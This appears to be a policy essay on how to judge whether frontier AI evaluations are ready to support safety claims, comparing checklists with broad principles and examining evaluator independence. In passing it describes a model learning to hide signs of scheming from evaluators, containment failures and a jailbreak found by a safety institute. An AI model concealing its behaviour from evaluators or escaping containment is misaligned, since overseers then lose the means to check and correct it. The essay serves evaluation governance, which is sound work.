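The simplest protection is to require evidence for every item. A team that ticks "we tried fine-tuning" also attaches the settings it used and the scores before and after. This makes a false answer riskier and lets a reviewer judge the quality of the work, but it takes time. The SaferAI researchers wrote more than 100,000 words to justify their scores for just over 100 pages of policies. Most review teams don't have time for that, so it makes sense to require full evidence for the gates and brief evidence for the rest.

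A reviewer can save more time by auditing items at random after the team has submitted its answers. If 2 of 20 answers are false, checking five gives a 45% chance of finding at least one of them, and checking ten gives a 76% chance. If only one answer is false, checking five gives just a 25% chance of finding it, so reviewers should check every gate and audit only the other items at random. A false answer should also carry a larger penalty than one lost point, such as a full review, or the team may decide that the risk is worth taking. An audit won't help much if the developer picks a lenient auditor or restricts the questions, so someone else should choose the auditor and set the scope.

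Withholding some tasks protects against training towards a known test. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on the private and shared tasks. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have been trained on them. SecureBio also adds *canary strings*, unique pieces of text that make leaked tasks easier to find. It forbids companies to train on its tests, and it reports only overall results so that developers can't target particular questions.

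This comparison needs many tasks of similar difficulty. With 50 shared and 50 private tasks, and a model that solves about half of them, a gap of less than 20 points could easily be chance. A private task may also stop being secret the first time an evaluator uses it. Singh and colleagues point out that a company that runs its own model for Chatbot Arena receives every prompt people send to it. It would receive an evaluator's questions in the same way, and could keep them unless it agreed not to. Private tasks also don't fix a badly chosen threshold or weak elicitation.

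To reduce selective reporting, Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish every result permanently and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. A readiness review could likewise require a log of every run, including abandoned ones and why they were stopped. A developer could leave out an entire set of runs, so outsiders can verify the log only if they can see the developer's computing records.

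Changing some items from one review to the next makes it harder to prepare for the list instead of the test, but scores from different years are then no longer comparable. The SaferAI researchers keep their method fixed so that they can track whether companies improve. A readiness checklist could keep its gates fixed and rotate its other items, with a public record of each change and the reason for it.

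The most direct way to counter the bias toward easy items is to state next to the score what the checklist leaves out. The Network's guidance calls for this in individual tests, but the practice is uncommon. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed (34%) explicitly specify which risks they cover. To be useful, the statement has to be specific. For example, evaluators could state that nobody checked whether the biology questions require practical laboratory skill, so a low score can't support a claim about novices in a laboratory. A general warning that the checklist is not exhaustive is too vague to help. Even a careful statement can include only omissions that someone has noticed, and only 2 of the 210 benchmarks were designed to find risks that nobody had foreseen.

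## Scorecards compared with open principles

A checklist covers only the faults its writers anticipated, and a developer can prepare for every item on it. The alternative is to state the aim broadly and make the developer convince a competent reviewer that the evaluation meets it. The requirement would then be "elicitation must match what a capable attacker could achieve" instead of "the team allowed at least 50 million tokens per attempt". A developer can't satisfy the broader requirement by ticking a box, but it is also harder to prove that the developer hasn't met it.

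### Rules and standards in law

Lawyers call this the choice between *rules* and *standards*. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, defines compliance in advance. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves the decision to whoever judges the case afterwards. Most scorecard items are rules, and open principles are standards in the legal sense. "Principle" is clearer here because evaluators also call documents such as AEF-1 "standards".

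Every rule sometimes gives the wrong result, either failing a good evaluation or passing a bad one. A rule requiring evaluations to last at least 20 business days would fail a three-day test that found a dangerous ability on the first day, and would pass a month of weak prompting. Someone applying a principle can judge both cases correctly, but only if they know what good elicitation looks like and are willing to tell a company that wants to launch when its elicitation is inadequate.

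Cost matters too. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply. Let R be the extra cost of writing a rule, r the cost of applying it once, and s the cost of applying the principle once. The rule is cheaper if the number of uses is greater than

R / (s − r).

Suppose experts need 400 hours to agree on a detailed rule for elicitation in cyber tests. Checking an evaluation against the rule takes 5 hours, while judging elicitation from scratch takes 25. The rule then saves as much time as it took to write after 20 evaluations. A developer that runs six such evaluations a year would need more than three years to reach 20, and the rule would probably be out of date by then. Ten developers sharing the rule, each running six a year, would reach that number in four months. Detailed rules therefore make most sense for steps that every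 evaluation has in common, such as recording the model version.

### What each does well

Scorecards make comparison possible. The SaferAI researchers could rank 12 companies because they had applied the same 65 criteria to each; 12 essays on good risk management would have been very hard to rank. Scorecards are also quick to use, which helps an outside team with a week of access, and other people can repeat the scoring. Factual questions are hard to answer evasively. Someone with the logs can check whether a team fine-tuned the model on 14 March as it claims, but whether its elicitation was "strong" is a matter of opinion.

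However, a test can pass a scorecard even when any competent reviewer would see that it is unsound. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final checkpoint won't be enough to assess scheming, and that outsiders should also examine earlier checkpoints, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. If a developer sees signs of scheming halfway through training and keeps training until they disappear, the model may only have learned to hide the behaviour, but the evaluation could still get full marks on a checklist written for final models.

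Defenders of scorecards can reply that expert judgement also fails, often under pressure. Before the attack on Hugging Face, a crude rule to stop after any unplanned internet access would have worked better than the judgement of OpenAI's staff. This is a good reply for faults that people can name in advance, but a scorecard would help with the scheming example only if someone had thought to list that case.

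A principle such as "the evidence must support the claim" does cover that example, because the developer would have to explain why a clean final test still counts as evidence after what happened in training. A developer that offers no explanation has failed to make its case, whereas a reviewer using a checklist would have to find an unmet item.

Principles also go out of date more slowly than checklists. If a 2024 checklist had set the budget at 1 million tokens, that budget would have been far too low by 2026, when AISI found models still improving at 100 million. A checklist written for a single chatbot may also not fit a group of agents. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents, introduces many more sources of variance.

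A principle can be so vague that nobody can violate it. The Frontier Model Forum says its members implement outside assessments "where appropriate" and in a "fit-for-purpose" way. It's hard to think of an assessment, or a decision not to have one, that would clearly conflict with those words.

A principle can sound firm and still leave open how it will be applied. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic's chief executive said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Yet people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own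 conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

Courts have dealt with similar vagueness in words like "reasonable" by deciding many cases and publishing their reasons, so that people can predict the next decision. Evaluators could do the same, but they would need reviewers whom developers don't control, published decisions, and a steady supply of cases. So far they have little of any of these.

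### Starting with principles and adding rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies the legal distinction between principles and rules to the regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems. It describes a spectrum from a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" to a duty to test for dangerous capabilities under one particular protocol. The right point on the spectrum can differ between requirements and change over time.

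They recommend that policymakers start mainly with principles, while writing rules where they already can. Regulators and third parties should closely oversee how developers comply, and governments should urgently build up their regulators' capacity. Over time, the approach should probably become more rule-based. This advice rests on seven assumptions:

- the risks are poorly understood and changing fast;
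- many safety practices are still new;
- developers are best placed to improve those practices;
- developers' incentives do not match the public interest;
- regulators have limited expertise and information;
- regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules;
- developers can handle regulatory uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be preferable if these assumptions turn out to be wrong.

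As of late 2026, the assumptions about risks and incentives look as strong as ever. The summer's containment failures surprised the organisations running the tests, and the dispute over publication shows that a developer's interests can conflict with the public's. Large developers can probably still handle uncertainty.

The other assumptions have weakened in places. Government institutes from several countries have agreed on detailed guidance for automated tests, so testing practice in that area is no longer so new, and governments can evidently write some of the detail. AISI and METR did much of the work on token budgets and time horizons, so developers are not the only innovators. AISI also had enough expertise and access to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5.

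Some requirements therefore seem ready to become rules, such as naming the checkpoint, keeping the final test items separate and testing the sandbox after every change. It is too early for a rule on whether elicitation was adequate or whether a model is hiding its behaviour. NIST's proposal not to prescribe test methods in detail fits this view.

The recommendation about oversight has fared worst, especially in the United States. NPR reports that the document executives from six companies signed at the White House in September signalled no government regulation for now. The companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Without an overseer to enforce principles, a few crude rules that anyone can check may protect the public better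 than good principles that only the developer applies. The European Union is closer to the original proposal because its AI Office supervises compliance with broadly worded duties, with enforcement powers due to begin in August 2026.

### What a reviewer can check

Five documents show how much the wording affects what outsiders can verify. AEF-1 is the closest to a scorecard. Transluce, the research laboratory that chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, dates it to December 2025 on its *Governance* page and calls it "a standard and checklist". The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from September 2026, sets out five broader conditions for evaluators who work inside a company. Apollo's terms for its assessment at OpenAI apply such principles to a single case. The EU Code of Practice sets requirements for the developers that sign it, and UK AISI's *International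 consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists practices that members of the International Network agree on.

| Document | A reviewer could check | A reviewer could not easily check |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Whether staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor; whether the evaluator disclosed funding and access | Whether a conflict of interest influenced the findings |
| Minimum conditions | Whether the developer owns the evaluator; whether payment depends on the findings | Whether independence is "meaningful" or other business is "significant" |
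| Apollo's terms at OpenAI | Whether both promised reports appear and explain their limitations | Whether OpenAI withheld evidence because it was unfavourable |
| EU Code of Practice | Whether outsiders took part and for how long; whether a repeat test gives the same result | Whether access was "appropriate"; whether the result holds outside the test |
| Network consensus | Whether evaluators set the objective beforehand, gave uncertainty estimates and reported each evaluation separately | Whether the estimate of performance was realistic |

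A precise question can miss relevant conflicts of interest. One item in AEF-1 asks whether any of the evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that this leaves out people who have just left the developer, recently consulted for it or have a job offer from it. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, for example, the answer was "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR appears to have told readers about the talks, but someone who read only the answer to this item would not have learned of them.

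AEF-1 also has a broader clause requiring evaluators to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Discussions about a job clearly fall under it. The document therefore already combines a principle with specific questions, but a hurried team could answer the questions and assume it had satisfied the principle.

Bak-Coleman wants better rules, modelled on other fields. The journal PNAS counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. American heart guidelines let an expert with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an earlier post by Bak-Coleman (2026), describes close funding and staffing ties among the Forum's 12 member organisations and the AI industry. A 48-month ban would probably exclude too many people, since experience at a developer is also useful for evaluating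 one. The heart guidelines' approach seems more practical in such a small field. Apollo Research has a stricter rule for financial interests, which excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from its evaluation.

A competitor's influence could produce the opposite bias, since a rival that controlled an evaluator might welcome a false alarm. AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar control by a rival. Bak-Coleman notes that in 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a firm that studies the internal workings of models, and that OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

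Disclosure is enough to satisfy much of AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says in its public reports if it thinks its access was insufficient and whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. Readers can check for those statements, but the statements don't make a short test stronger.

The Forum's letter calls for access equivalent to that of a developer's highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is narrower, covering only agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's agreements fall short of its chief executive's pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

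The agreement has a useful way of handling information that outsiders can't check. Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, though readers still won't know why OpenAI declined.

Under the EU Code, evaluations should have internal validity (a sound method), external validity (results that hold outside the test) and reproducibility. A reviewer with enough access can check reproducibility by running the test again. External validity is much harder to check before anyone has used the model. Developers and evaluators can easily disagree about what "appropriate" access means, so researchers have proposed access levels to define it. The terms "qualified" and "independent" are also broad when applied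 to evaluators, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* introduces an AI Office workshop report that considers what they mean.

UK AISI describes consensus on broad practices, but not on how tightly to standardise them. Members agree that evaluators need some quality assurance, such as reading transcripts, even when resources are limited. They also consider report templates effective, but discussion participants could not agree on how flexible the templates should be. AISI published its October 2026 list of urgent technical practices after its own containment incident, and such failures may turn broad advice into specific requirements.

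### Evidence from medicine and nursing homes

Nobody appears to have tested scorecards against principles for AI evaluations. Other fields have comparative evidence, although it applies to AI only by analogy.

Medical schools examine students in short consultations with actors who play patients. An examiner can use a checklist to tick off the questions a student asks, or give an overall rating. In 1999 Brian Hodges and colleagues compared the two methods by having 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family doctors each carry out two 15-minute interviews. The experienced doctors received the best overall ratings but the worst checklist scores.

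One explanation is that experts need fewer questions. On a 30-item checklist, a student who covers 24 items scores 80%, while a doctor who asks only the 15 that matter for this patient scores 50%. Similarly, an AI evaluator who sees that refusals are ruining a test and spends most of the week removing them could lose points for the items they skipped.

However, the study does not prove that the overall ratings were right. The three groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they diagnosed the patients, so the examiners may have rewarded confidence or a practised manner.

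Later research is more favorable to checklists. In 2015 Jonathan Ilgen and colleagues reviewed 45 studies that used both checklists and overall ratings to score simulated medical tasks. Examiners agreed with one another about equally well on both (0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for overall ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement). Overall ratings were more consistent from one test station to the next, and the same rating form could be used for different tasks, while each task needed its own checklist. If this carried over to AI, skilled reviewers could apply a principle about as consistently as a checklist. But medical examiners watch the performance themselves, while a readiness reviewer often relies on what the developer provides.

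John and Valerie Braithwaite compared nursing-home inspections in the United States and Australia in the late 1980s and early 1990s. American inspectors had hundreds of specific rules, while Australian inspectors had 31 broad standards, including one that a home should be homelike. They concluded that the Australian ratings were more reliable. American inspectors couldn't check every rule on a visit, so different inspectors concentrated on different rules.

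Suppose a home breaks 20 of 500 rules, and two inspectors each have time to check 100 chosen at random. On average, each inspector finds four violations, but they have fewer than one in common. With 31 standards, both inspectors could check them all.

The comparison is limited because the evidence on American inspections came mainly from fieldwork, and because Australian inspectors also discussed their findings in teams, which may have helped them agree regardless of the wording. Agreement also doesn't show that a rating is correct. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that adding items always makes a readiness review more reliable, especially when the reviewer has only a day or two.

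### A borderline case: Accenture at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. The two companies had already announced a partnership in December 2025 that includes a joint business group. Suppose Accenture tests a model and finds no dangerous capability, and Anthropic wants to cite the result in public. Was Accenture independent enough for the evaluation to be ready to support that claim?

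The evaluation could do well on a scorecard based on the AEF-1 items above. Nothing indicates that Anthropic controls Accenture or that payment depends on the findings. The evaluators work for Accenture, so the item about simultaneous employment gets a "No", even if some of their colleagues sell services based on Anthropic's models. The relationship is also public.

A reviewer applying the principle of meaningful independence would probably reach the opposite conclusion, because Accenture has a commercial interest in the success of Anthropic's products. The Forum's letter rules out evaluators with other "significant commercial business" with the developer. Accenture could argue that the joint group is a small part of a company with roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. But the group could be very important to the managers responsible for it, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about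 whether to judge its significance by its share of the company or by its importance to those managers.

The principle gives the better answer here, at least for a clean result. In the earlier example, a test with 90% sensitivity left a 2.4% chance of danger after a clean result. If commercial pressure leads the evaluator to play down three in ten of the dangers it finds, the effective sensitivity falls to 63%, and the chance of danger after a clean result rises to about 8.5%. There is no evidence that Accenture would do this, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

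A report of danger would be more credible than usual, because Accenture would be acting against its commercial interest by making it. The evaluation is therefore ready to be used to look for warnings, but not to reassure the public. Anthropic could make it suitable for both by giving up any right to approve the report, paying through an independent fund, and having the main tests repeated by a second evaluator that has no other business with Anthropic. Anthropic says it is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

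### A mixed form

A team can combine scorecards and open principles by using rules for questions of fact and principles for questions of judgement. For example, it could set a few requirements that must be met, and also require a written argument and an independent reviewer.

The gates should be factual, and few enough for one person to check in a day. Four would cover much of the ground:

- the team recorded its claim and decision rule before the run;
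- the plan names the exact model version and explains how the team dealt with refusals and filters;
- someone has tested the containment since its last change, and a named person can stop the run;
- nobody who signs the conclusion has a financial stake in the developer or is discussing a job there.

The written argument covers what the gates can't. In a few pages, the team explains why a reader should believe a clean result, lists the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart want developers to justify, describes what evidence would show each one to be false, and names the methods it skipped. AISI has already used a similar combination for safeguards, publishing *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* with a template for applying them. A template makes arguments easier to compare without reducing them to a total score.

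The reviewer then looks for the most likely way the argument could be wrong. The reviewer may decide that the team can rely on either result, that only a positive result will be informative, or that the team shouldn't run the test. If the reviewer finds the argument unconvincing, the team can't use a negative result to reassure anyone. The developer should not choose the reviewer, and the reviewer should publish the reasons for the decision.

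The time the review takes matters most when access is short. Two days of review add 10% to a 20-day evaluation but 50% to a four-day one, such as SecureBio's test of Astra. Much of the argument doesn't require the model, so the reviewer can read it before access begins and check only the gates on the first day.

Reviewers could also use published verdicts to develop the rules that Schuett and colleagues expect to emerge over time. If they reject the same shortcut in several evaluations, they can make avoiding it a gate. A gate should probably become a matter of judgement again if they keep granting exceptions to it.

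Outsiders can't rank written arguments as easily as they can compare which gates each developer passed on a scorecard. This approach also depends on a small pool of qualified reviewers, and a friendly one could approve a weak argument without breaking any rule. Publishing the argument, with hazardous details removed, at least lets a second expert challenge the verdict.
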